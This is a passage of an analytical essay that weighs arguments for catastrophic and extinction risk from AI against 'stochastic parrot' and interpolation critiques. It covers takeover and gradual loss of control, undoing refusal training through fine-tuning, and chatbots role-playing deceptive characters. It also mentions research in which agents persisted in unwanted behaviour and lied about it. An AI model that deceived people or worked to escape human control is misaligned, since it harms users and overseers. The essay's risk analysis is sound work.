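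The same history also supports a more reassuring reading. Aum had trained scientists and its own weapons programmes, yet fell far short of what it intended. It may have lacked tacit knowledge, skill that people pick up by practice in a laboratory and rarely write down. A model trained on text would be a poor source of it. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute that the need for tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and warn that safety assessments which count on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Their example shows that a determined attacker can sometimes get past the barrier, but it concerns explosives, and growing a virus may demand different skills. Trials that measure how much models help novices are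 better evidence than either case.

Attackers also sometimes lack materials rather than knowledge. Nielsen mentions that Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb. At least two people later worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. A model that explained the design perfectly would not make the material easier to get. So the misuse argument is strongest for weapons whose ingredients are easier to obtain than the expertise.

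Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an openly available model to make it far more helpful with pandemic agents. Anyone can try this with a model whose weights they can download, but not with one that stays on its company's servers.

Nielsen argues that a model can add something even when the information is already public, because much of an outstanding scientist's work consists of putting published results together. A good answer to a well-chosen question can save a novice months of reading papers that he cannot judge. This argument holds even if the model only recombines its training data, because the recombination is what the novice lacks.

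Nielsen himself makes a larger claim, and he assumes throughout that AI already outperforms people at almost everything. He does not accept that his worry is about misuse rather than rogue AI, because he is concerned about the power such systems give to whoever or whatever controls them. His imagined cultist asks for a virus that combines several dangerous traits found separately in nature. Nobody has made that virus, so designing it would take more than repeating what experts know. His essay supports the misuse argument on motives and safeguards, but his main scenario belongs with the arguments that depend on superhuman performance.

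*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that a system with expertise in one dangerous field can cause disaster while being mediocre at everything else. It concedes that loss of control requires artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do almost everything humans can. A similar distinction applies here, because a narrow skill can still go beyond what humans already know, as AlphaGo Zero's did at Go. Helping non-experts to build a dirty bomb, one of the article's examples, needs only existing knowledge, but another, helping an expert to develop a novel biological weapon, may need new science. The article predicts that the first risks on the scale of whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area, which would require more capable models than the chatbot Hendrycks and colleagues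 describe.

Nielsen thinks the best sceptical response is that societies can screen orders for genetic material, control laboratory equipment and use the police, and will have AI to help them. But he doubts that institutions can keep up with superhuman systems. The response is much stronger if a model knows only what experts know, because the people who defend against these weapons have the same knowledge. It still fails if one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, since defenders would have to stop every attack.

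### Handing over the work

The argument about gradual loss of control does not require anyone to intend harm. *What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a world that becomes much better at reaching measurable goals than unmeasurable ones. For example, a police force may want less crime but measure complaints. A system that learns to reduce complaints may do so partly by preventing crime and partly by hiding it, and if hiding crime is easier, the system will come to do mostly that. The same thing happens in companies that measure profit and media that measure attention. People eventually lose the ability to tell how things are going, because the systems that inform them also work towards the wrong measures. The second half of the essay describes AI systems that actively seek influence, and is closer to the takeover arguments.

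*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose influence over economies, cultures and states without any sudden leap in AI capability or any plan by AI systems to take over. It starts from the observation that these systems serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. When AI can do this work more cheaply, an organisation that keeps people in charge of it loses ground to one that does not. People then have less bargaining power, and losing it in one area weakens them in others. For example, a government funded by taxes on automated firms has less reason to listen to voters who might otherwise have restrained those firms.

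An AI can replace people without being better at their work. Suppose a firm earns 100 from a piece of work and pays a person 50 to do it. An AI could do it for 5, but the poorer result would earn only 80. Switching raises the firm's profit from 50 to 75, so it switches. Competitors then have to do the same or charge higher prices than it does. Each decision makes sense for the organisation that makes it, and no single decision gives away control of anything important.

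Benjamin Boudreaux, another of the RAND experts, describes the danger as a slow-moving catastrophe like climate change. He says it needs no superintelligence and continues harms that people can already see. The first steps have precedents in systems with nothing like human intelligence. Nielsen points to trading algorithms, which contributed to a 2010 crash in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes, and to the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, which he describes as an automatic system for nuclear retaliation. He also asks whether a society that found Facebook harmful could turn it off, given how many powerful interests depend on it.

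A person can formally make a decision without having much control over it. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) gives an example from the war with Iran. An American strike hit a primary school and killed as many as 180 people, and by the column's account the military had relied on AI to identify the target. The head of US Central Command has said that humans will always decide what to shoot, and that AI reduces processes of hours or days to seconds. The columnist blames the humans, which seems right as a matter of responsibility, but someone with seconds to approve a machine's suggestion can do little to check it.

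These cases show that people suffered after delegating too much, not that they became unable to reverse the decision. Markets recovered from the 2010 crash. Jonathan Welburn, on the same RAND panel, fears a collapse in which the owners of capital hold all the wealth and make all the decisions. He expects it to be temporary, though with harm lasting generations, and thinks policy can still prevent the worst. Karnofsky is even less worried about unemployment and misinformation. He considers them real concerns but thinks civilisation is robust, since it came through two world wars without seeming close to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people rebuilt after those wars because every institution still needed them.

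The critic's view of language models weakens this argument in one respect. If AI fails whenever something unusual happens, organisations will have to keep people to handle those cases, and those people can refuse to work. A power company whose automated controls need an engineer during every emergency still depends on engineers. Humans would lose control permanently only if AI were reliable enough to run almost everything essential without them, including when things go wrong.

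### Imitating people who deceive

A language model that only imitates people could still do harm, because people lie, steal and hold on to power, and they write about it at length. This counts against critics' frequent suggestion that language models are harmless because they are mere imitators. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. The training text contains confidence tricks, blackmail letters and many stories about computers that fight back when someone tries to switch them off. If a conversation begins to resemble such a story, the most probable continuation may be what its character would do next.

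On this account, a chatbot has no wish to survive, but it may produce the words and actions of a character who does. The result is an unpleasant conversation if the model can only print text, but if it can send emails, move money or run programs, the character's actions affect the world. Shanahan and colleagues note that if a chatbot tricks a user out of real money, learning that it was only role-playing does little to help the user.

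This argument requires less capability than any of the others, since even a stochastic parrot, which only recombines patterns from its training text, could play a harmful character. Imitation explains why a model might act harmfully, but the model's other skills limit how much harm it can do. The character is also unstable, because a change of subject may end it and developers train models heavily to stay in the role of a helpful assistant. A single episode is therefore more likely to end in fraud or sabotage than in mass death. The danger grows if very many copies face the same situation, because they may all continue the story in the same way. That would give Karnofsky's copies the shared aim that he has to assume, though it is hard to see how an improvised role would keep them working together for years.

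*Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes a subtler problem. Imagine a model that does nothing except predict text, and a user who wants it to write an excellent research paper. The user gives it the opening of such a paper and lets it continue. To predict the rest, the model has to allow for who the author might be, and as AI systems write more of the world's text, the author becomes more likely to be one of them. Suppose AI systems write a tenth of all papers in some field, and that 10 percent of their papers are outstanding, compared with 1 percent of those by people. The chance that an outstanding paper has an AI author is then

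(0.1 × 0.10) ÷ (0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.53

The model would be more likely than not to imitate an AI, and if it predicts that this AI has harmful goals, its output may serve those goals. Asking for better work than any human could produce makes the model even more likely to imitate an AI, so Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking only for text that people could write.

Their scenario requires more of a model than the role-play argument does, because a model that predicts what an unknown future AI would write must reason about something absent from its training data. If it can only recombine human text, it will instead imitate fictional AIs, which may also behave badly but are no better at science than the novelists who invented them.

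### How much of the work is unfamiliar

Critics can reply that some of these arguments quietly assume the ability they claim to do without. No two real projects are alike. An agent that runs a business for a year will meet a bankrupt supplier, a new regulation or a customer with a strange complaint, and a small chance of trouble at each step adds up. Suppose a task has n steps, a fraction u of them are unfamiliar in a way that matters, and the model copes with an unfamiliar step with probability g. If it never fails at a familiar step and never recovers from a failure, the chance that it finishes is

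(1 − u(1 − g))ⁿ

If each step of a 1,000-step task has a 1 percent chance of being unfamiliar, a model that always fails on unfamiliar steps finishes about one attempt in 23,000. A model that handles nine in ten unfamiliar steps finishes 37 percent of its attempts, and one that handles 99 in 100 finishes 90 percent.

The formula underestimates real agents, because they can look things up and try again after noticing a mistake, and their developers can add past failures to the training data. The objection is still correct about long tasks. A system that did a skilled person's job for months without help would have to generalise out of distribution at least a little. It would need the everyday adaptability of a competent employee, which is far less than the leap into unknown physics and biology that Soares describes.

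The objection is strongest against the argument from defeat by numbers. Renting servers, hiring people and writing software are familiar jobs, but nobody has defeated all of humanity, so there are no examples to learn from. The opponents would also try to create situations that the copies could not handle, as the attackers of KataGo did. The plan could survive the failure of a few copies, but copies of one model are likely to share a weakness, and an opponent who finds it can use it against all of them.

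Misuse depends much less on models going beyond their training, because a human attacker can deal with the surprises and ask the model for help with the parts it knows. A model playing a harmful role may need to write only one convincing email. In the gradual handover, organisations can change the work to suit the machine. They already make customers choose from menus because computers handle those better than free speech, and a warehouse can put its shelves where a robot expects them. Such changes can be made to much of the work in offices and factories, but there is no obvious way to make them to wars, epidemics or political crises.

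So a critic who says that models do not generalise out of distribution at all has a good reply to Karnofsky, but must also predict that models will keep failing at long and varied work however much training they get. If models start to succeed at such work, the critic will have to either withdraw the claim about generalisation or stop treating it as reassuring.

### Catastrophe and extinction

The other objection grants that ordinary abilities could cause a catastrophe but denies that they could end humanity. A team at RAND examined this in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They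 asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

The team found that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but that people would survive it. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the blasts could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few weapons to irradiate all usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND Wargames To See If AI Could Wipe Out Humanity* lists ways the report considers that AI could start such a war, including a government giving AI a part in launch decisions and AI deceiving officials with false messages or sensor data. Neither requires an ability that people lack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the report concludes that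 safeguards in the command systems would prevent AI from starting a nuclear war "at present", but that this could change if governments build AI into the chain of decision.

The team did judge disease a plausible extinction threat, although the standard for extinction is very high. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually restore the species. Even to reduce 8 billion people to 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but one in two million. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100 percent lethality, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and an AI would have to find and kill them by other means. The simplest misuse argument describes the release of a known pathogen such as smallpox, which would fall far short of causing extinction.

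The researchers found the climate scenario more plausible than they had expected. Ordinary global warming would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, and a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave nowhere to live. The chemistry is already known, so an AI would not need to discover anything. It would, however, have to organise production on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitoring, and no human organisation has come close to managing or concealing anything that large.

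Vermeer's team found that in all three scenarios an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to win human help and avoid detection, and the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed. The aim is a propensity, and the rest are mostly familiar kinds of skill needed to an unfamiliar degree. The ability to keep operating is the hardest to learn from human examples, since every existing computer depends on people for repairs and power. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

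Other accounts of the study are more dismissive than Vermeer's. The Los Angeles Times column says that the researchers could not rule out extinction threats but "thought they probably should be". Vermeer's own article says that it is not absurd to think AI could one day kill everyone, though doing so would be immensely hard and could not happen by accident. The column also quotes him as calling forecasts of extinction "prophecies", because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. These two positions are compatible, since someone can consider an outcome possible and still think that nobody knows how to estimate its probability.

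Experts disagree even about the better-studied dangers. A commission of dozens of experts in the medical journal *The Lancet* assessed 17 threats to human health and judged that two could cause extinction this century: nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the journal considers both unlikely. Because the commission stresses worldwide famine after a nuclear war, it is more pessimistic about such a war than RAND is. It also includes loss of control to a general AI under malicious use, so its finding covers more than misuse with existing knowledge.

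Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* offers a reply that does not depend on any of these estimates. It argues that an AI which had already taken control could order some people to kill others, as human rulers have done, and take as long as it liked to reach the survivors. This answers the problem of isolated communities, but only by assuming that control is already lost, which is what the arguments about numbers and gradual handover are meant to establish. More importantly for those arguments, RAND considered only the death of every human being, while existential risk also includes a permanent loss of control. If people lived on indefinitely under systems they could not overrule, Kulveit and colleagues would have been right, even though RAND would not count this as extinction.

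The misuse and role-play arguments therefore give much stronger reason to fear catastrophe than to fear extinction. Gradual loss of control leads directly to an existential outcome, but it requires models to be more reliable than mere imitators would be. None of the arguments, including those about takeover, misgeneralisation and self-improvement, strictly requires an emergent ability.

| Argument | Out-of-distribution generalisation | Emergent ability | Superhuman performance | Further training |
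|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat by numbers | Some, for long tasks against human opponents | No | Not by any single copy | Yes, until a model can do any remote job |
| Misuse of existing knowledge | Little, since the attacker handles surprises | No | No | No, if the model already has the knowledge |
| Gradual loss of control | Some, or people keep control of unusual cases | No | No, cheap and adequate work is enough | Yes, as AI takes over more jobs |
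| Harmful imitation | Little for role play, more for predicting future AIs | No | No | No |
| Takeover with technology that people lack | Probably, unless experiments give enough feedback | No | Yes | One possible source of the skill |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes: modest in experiments, extreme in the sharp left turn | No | Not for the failure itself, but for most takeover scenarios | Not for the failure itself, but to make the skill dangerous |
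| Self-improvement | Not to begin with, perhaps later for research judgement | No | Only as the end result, in the fast version | Yes |

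## The stochastic parrot and interpolation claims

Several of these arguments weaken if models cannot generalise out of distribution. Those who doubt this ability usually argue either that a language model processes words without any access to their meaning, or that it only interpolates between its training examples. People use both claims loosely, and the consequences for risk depend on which version they mean.

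### The octopus and the parrot

The argument about meaning is older than the phrase "stochastic parrot". In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Form is the words themselves, as marks or sounds. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to convey by it. That intent always concerns something outside language.

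They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages the small talk. Then the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how to improve it, and later she asks how to fight off a bear with sticks. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, a stick or a bear, so its replies are useless.

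Bender and Koller's conclusion applies only to training on form alone. They accept that a system might learn meaning if its text came with data that connect it to the world, for example if program code came with tests that check what the code does. Gyges points out in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that developers now train models on images paired with text, and use reinforcement learning on tasks where code either runs or fails. By Bender and Koller's standard, those models have at least partial access to meaning.

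Gyges also objects that the conclusion follows from the definition. If meaning requires something outside language and the training data contain only language, no experiment could show that a model had learned meaning. The objection is correct, but the octopus story also implies that the octopus will fail at new practical problems, which can be tested. Language models can now explain how to build a catapult, but that is a poor test because their training text, unlike the telegrams, often discusses catapults. Gyges gives a better example. Researchers asked an early version of GPT-4, supposedly trained on text alone, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and resting the laptop on top. Probably nobody had written down that problem before, but a single answer that researchers chose to publish does not show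 how often such answers are right.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) define a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text, and describe it as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. They warn that because people read fluent text as if somebody meant it, extremists could fill recruitment boards with invented sympathisers. They also cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. Users might also ask a model for "dangerous knowledge" and treat its answers as clues for their own searches. The paper's example of such knowledge is tax avoidance, but the same concern applied to pathogens is close to the misuse argument. The passage that introduces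 the parrot leads directly into these harms and draws no conclusion for or against catastrophic risk.

The paper's authors have since come to differ in their views. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, co-wrote a 2025 paper that advises against autonomous agents on safety grounds and accepts that models do far more than parrot. Bender still defends the original description. According to the post, which opposes their view, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call language models "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete" in *The AI Con* (2025), and consider it a confusion to apply words such as "understanding", "reasoning" or "belief" to them. If this account is accurate, part of their defence is a rule about which words to use, and that rule does not predict any task at which a model will fail.

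Yudkowsky and Soares use the hospital report described earlier to answer the parrot claim. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* argues that a program tracking only which words go together would predict the ammonia level badly, so training strengthens whatever inside the model captures facts about livers and ammonia. This is a good answer to the claim that training on text cannot produce anything tied to the world, but it doesn't show whether what a model has captured still works in situations nobody has written about.

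### Seven claims under one name

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven claims that people make when they call models "stochastic parrots". Critics with very different views can all agree on the label, and a critic who loses the argument over one claim can switch to another without saying so.

| Version | What it claims about language models | The post's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only follow the frequencies with which words succeed each other | Refuted |
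| Optimisation artefact | Their apparent skill is brittle and collapses in unfamiliar situations | Weak or refuted |
| Unreasoning | They lack the internal process that reasoning requires | Weak or refuted |
| Frozen | They cannot revise their beliefs | Refuted |
| Teleological | They have no real goals | Weak |
| Social-normative | They cannot answer for what they say | Defensible, but about social status |
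| Spiritual | They lack something that no computation can supply | Impossible to refute |

The post is about whether the claims are true, and whether they are reassuring is a separate matter.

The Markovian version would be very reassuring. It describes older programs, called n-gram systems, which counted how often each word followed the last few. One trained on Jane Austen produced "You are uniformly charming!" and, within a few words, "a smile of associating". A program that becomes incoherent so quickly cannot carry out a plan. But modern models can't work this way, because almost any prompt a paragraph long is new and a table of counts would have no entry for it. They have to respond based on some learned similarity to other text. Strictly speaking, a model that reads a limited amount of text at a time is still a Markov chain, with all of that text as its state. So is any computer with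 finite memory, so being a Markov chain does not by itself usefully limit what a model can do. A commenter on the post doubts that Bender and colleagues meant this version, since their paper treats the step from n-grams to modern models as a large one.

The claim about brittle skill matters most for risk. If it is true, a model is less dangerous as an opponent, because people can defeat it by creating situations it hasn't encountered, but more dangerous as part of a system that must not fail, such as a power grid. The post describes the claim as in decline because models now reason at expert level in mathematics, but success at hard problems doesn't rule out brittleness. KataGo was superhuman at Go and still lost to a strategy that an amateur could learn.

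A model that gets the same results without the right internal process is no safer. Chess engines beat human players by examining millions of positions, which no human does. The missing process becomes relevant if it would cause the model to fail. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues that they cannot generalise systematically without explicit symbols and rules. He once put the chance that current approaches will fail to reach human-level general AI at about 90 percent. His argument is stronger than many reports of failed tests because it identifies a cause that would persist in later models. But developers already connect models to software that handles symbols exactly, such as programs that run code, so even if Marcus is right about the model alone, he could be wrong about the system people use.

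If models could not revise their beliefs at all, an AI fighting humanity could not adapt to what its opponents did, and Karnofsky's scenario would be much less plausible. The post says the claim that models cannot revise their beliefs has been refuted, because they learn from their prompts, keep notes in external storage and use tools. That conclusion may be premature, since reading notes about a job is different from having become good at it, and a model with fixed weights has to start from the notes each time. The risk of misuse would hardly change either way, because a model can answer a question about a known poison without forming new beliefs.

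The claim that models have no real goals could undercut the first premise of the takeover argument, but only if it means that models will not keep working towards an outcome. If it means that nothing inside them resembles desire, the premise is unaffected, because the agent that skilfully followed the wrong expert past every obstacle, losing points, did not need desires to do so. The post cites research in which agents persisted in unwanted behaviour and lied about it. In cases of misuse, a person supplies the goal.

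The social version makes models look more dangerous. If a model can't be held accountable for what it says or does, giving it decisions removes a person who could be blamed, sued or dismissed. Bender and colleagues make this point about synthetic text, which can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. The spiritual version has no bearing on risk, because a weapon works equally well whether or not its designer is conscious.

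The same commenter adds an eighth version, that models lack any connection to the physical world. If so, one would expect them to do badly in a laboratory or factory but much better at attacking computers, where the whole environment is text and code and a failed attempt immediately produces an error message.

### Inside and outside the data

Interpolation sounds more precise than parroting, and it is easy to define for a single measurement. If a model learned from patients aged 20 to 60, a prediction for a 40-year-old is interpolation and one for an 80-year-old is extrapolation. But a model represents a photograph or a sentence as a list of many numbers, so "between the examples" needs a definition that works in many dimensions.

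The usual one is the convex hull. Let the training examples be N points x₁, …, x_N, each a list of d numbers. Their convex hull is

Hull(X) = { λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1 }

The convex hull of a set of examples is the set of all their weighted averages. For pins in a flat board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when a new point is inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolates when the point is outside. Researchers had used these words for years without defining them this way. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adopts the definition and notes in a footnote that its authors found no earlier one in the machine learning literature.

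By this definition, models hardly ever interpolate. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a theorem that they credit to Bárány and Füredi. Suppose the examples and the new point are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that the new point falls inside the hull tends to

- 1 if N > 2^(d/2) / d
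- 0 if N < 2^(d/2) / d

For d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰ ÷ 100, or about 11 trillion examples. This figure is best treated as a minimum, because Bárány and Füredi's original result concerns whether any of the N points lies inside the hull of the others, and one such point can exist long before a new point is likely to fall inside. With far fewer than 11 trillion examples, a new point will almost certainly fall outside. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has about a million training images, each consisting of 150,528 numbers.

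In many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. The outermost 5 percent of the radius contains about 10 percent of the area of a flat disc, but 99.4 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. Nearly every point is therefore close to the edge in some direction, so nearly every new point falls outside the region the old ones span.

The problem persists inside a trained network, even though the network turns an image into a more orderly set of numbers. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a network trained on ImageNet that represents each image internally as 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of the 512, chosen at random, 90 percent of ImageNet's test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped to 26 percent with 20 numbers and 1 percent with 30. They conclude that models in use are extrapolating, and that extrapolation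 in this sense is a weak indicator of how well a model will do.

This refutes the claim that models only interpolate, if interpolating means staying within the convex hull of the training data. But extrapolation in this sense is no evidence that a model could master an unknown field of physics, because even recognising a cat in a new photograph, taken with the same camera as the training photographs, counts as extrapolation.

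### Interpolation on a learned surface

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed the ARC puzzles to test whether programs can work out unfamiliar rules, thinks the hull is the wrong test. In the second edition of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2021), he points out that averaging the pixels of two handwritten digits usually gives a smudge that is not a digit. Real images occupy a thin, curved surface inside the space of all possible pixel patterns. Training finds an approximation of that surface, and the network interpolates along it rather than averaging pixels.

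A clock face shows the difference. If the twelve hour marks are the training examples, their hull is the twelve-sided shape formed by joining neighbouring marks with straight lines. A point on the rim at half past two lies outside that shape, so it needs extrapolation by the hull definition. Along the rim, however, it lies between the marks for two and three, so reaching it is interpolation. If the examples had covered only the marks from twelve to six, the mark for nine would need extrapolation by either definition.

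Some evidence supports this picture. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, took the activity in the last hidden layer of trained networks and compressed it with an autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe data with as few numbers as it can. The activity needed only a few dimensions, and better networks needed fewer. In the compressed space, most test points fell inside the hull of the training points. Balestriero and colleagues had left the network's coordinates as they were, so a curved surface would have stayed curved in their test, which probably explains much of the disagreement. But Bonnasse-Gahot also found that even in the compressed space, being inside the hull did not seem to be the relevant criterion. Distance to the nearest training examples may matter more.

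Chollet's version is more plausible than the hull version and harder to test. There is no agreed way to determine what surface a large language model has learned, so a critic can respond to any success by saying that the task must have been on it. The claim can be tested only if the critic names in advance some tasks that lie off the surface. Chollet did so with his puzzles, and he changed his assessment when the results changed. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 did well on the first set, he called it a genuine breakthrough and said it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, though he did not consider it human-level general AI. He suggested that o3 searches among possible chains of reasoning for one that solves the puzzle. On that view, the limit applies to a network that answers in one pass, and a system that searches before it answers can partly overcome it.

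He writes in his textbook that interpolation gives local generalisation, the ability to cope with things very close to what a model has seen, and he had never claimed that it was useless. The strongest form of the interpolation claim is therefore that models work near their data and fail far from it. How reassuring that is depends on how much lies near the data.

### Combining skills

Even a model that only recombines its training data could do things that appear nowhere in the data. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) present their theory as an alternative to the view that everything a model does was already somewhere in its training text. They note that people use this view to play down worries about AI safety.

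In Arora and Goyal's theory, each passage of text requires a few basic skills, drawn at random from a long list. Understanding one passage might require recognizing irony, knowing some tax law and counting. They measure a model's competence at a skill by its success on multiple-choice questions about passages that need that skill, and its competence at a set of skills by its success on passages that need all of them.

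The number of sets grows very fast. With 1,000 basic skills, the number of different sets of five is

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, made up of 150 billion passages of 100 tokens each. Even if every passage used a different set of five skills, the training text would contain less than 2 percent of the possible sets. A model that can handle 10 percent of them, or 825 billion, must therefore handle hundreds of billions that weren't in its training text. Arora and Goyal make the same argument in general terms, and they think the real list of skills may include tens of thousands.

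That would be only a counting exercise if models could not in fact handle new sets. The theory gives a reason to expect that they can, starting from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size and its prediction error. For one family of models the law is

L(N, D) = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is now the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the part that no model can remove, because people themselves could continue a text in several ways. The other two terms measure the model's own shortfall, and this is where its misunderstandings show up. If a sentence contains a pronoun that no human would misread and the model is split evenly between two readings, it has an avoidable error of log 2, or about 0.69. Making N and D ten times larger cuts the avoidable error roughly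 in half.

Arora and Goyal then prove that as this error falls, competence at sets of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. The intuition is that understanding a passage requires all its skills at once. A model that misunderstands only 5 percent of passages makes few mistakes, and because the skills are mixed at random, those mistakes cannot be concentrated on most of the possible sets.

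The proof depends on that random mixing, and on test passages that come from the same distribution as the training text. Real text does not mix skills randomly. Far more passages combine cooking with humour than virology with shipping schedules, so a model may be weakest at the combinations that people rarely write about. The theory also does not cover skills that are missing from the list. It supports the view that a model can combine familiar skills in ways it has never seen, but not that it can invent a skill nobody has.

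### Averaging away human error

The model in Yudkowsky and Soares's hospital example, which predicts what doctors write, must also predict their mistakes. If a third of doctors misread some symptom, the ideal predictor will produce the wrong diagnosis a third of the time. This might seem to imply that an imitator can never be better than the people it imitates.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that this is right in one case. Suppose k experts contribute equally to the training data and a model learns their combined behaviour perfectly. If R(fᵢ) is the average score of expert i, the model's score is

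R(model) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)) ÷ k

If a model chooses each answer as often as the experts did, it cannot beat the best expert, because its score is an average of theirs and an average cannot exceed its largest member. Developers can change how often the model chooses each answer with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, answers are picked in proportion to the model's probabilities. Near 0, the most probable answer is almost always picked.

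Suppose that in a chess position, each player finds the best move 40 percent of the time and makes each of six different mistakes 10 percent of the time. Copying the players' moves in proportion to how often they make them gives the best move 40 percent of the time, while always choosing the most common move gives it every time.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small language models on the written moves of human games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. The training data included no board positions, rules or information about the players' skill. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. By the usual formula for chess ratings, a player can expect to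 score about 95 percent against an opponent rated 500 points lower.

This result is a clean counterexample to the idea that a model trained by imitation can't outperform the people it imitates, because the models used no reinforcement learning or search. The gain came mostly from a small number of positions where individual players tend to blunder in different ways. But 1500 is an ordinary rating on Lichess, so although the models surpassed the players they were trained on, they remained far below the best humans. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in its data.

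Voting also fails when people share a mistake. If 45 percent of players make the same bad move and 40 percent find the best one, the model will make the bad move every time and play that position worse than the people it learned from.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later tested averaging and combination in the same setting in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could already know them. They then simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, and trained GPT-2, an early language model, on what these experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. This was possible because about 20 of the experts agreed on any true answer, while the other 80 spread their errors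 over many false ones. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

Abreu and colleagues also examined what happens when experts share misconceptions. A model can still do better than any of them if people write more about what they know than about what they don't. With two experts, a and b, this requires that

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well each expert does on a question, g is how likely it is that a text on that question comes from that expert, and E is the average over all questions. Whoever is better on a topic must also tend to write more of the text about it. This is a reasonable description of cryptography or maritime law, and a less reasonable one of nutrition or conspiracy theories.

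The last mechanism Abreu and colleagues study is closest to Arora and Goyal's. One expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that writer was born, but neither knows where the book's author was born. A model trained on both can answer if it learns to chain two facts, and Abreu and colleagues argue that it will tend to do so when chaining is simpler than memorising every answer separately. They report that their experiments confirm the conditions for all three mechanisms, and that each depends on varied experts. The facts in these experiments are short and have one right answer, so it is uncertain how far the results extend to a research problem, where someone must first notice that two facts belong together.

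### If the strongest versions are true

The most defensible version of the critics' claim is that models are competent only close to what they learned from their training data. If that is right, it would rule out the sharp left turn, but it would not make models safe within the range where they are competent.

The surface would include an enormous number of combinations that nobody has tried. If just one in a million of the 8.25 trillion sets of five skills were useful for causing mass harm, there would be more than 8 million of them. This weakens the argument that misuse is less worrying because defenders already know whatever a model has learned from experts. Defenders may know each skill but not have thought of combining them. They can also use models to look for dangerous combinations, but they have to search for all of them, while an attacker needs only one that works.

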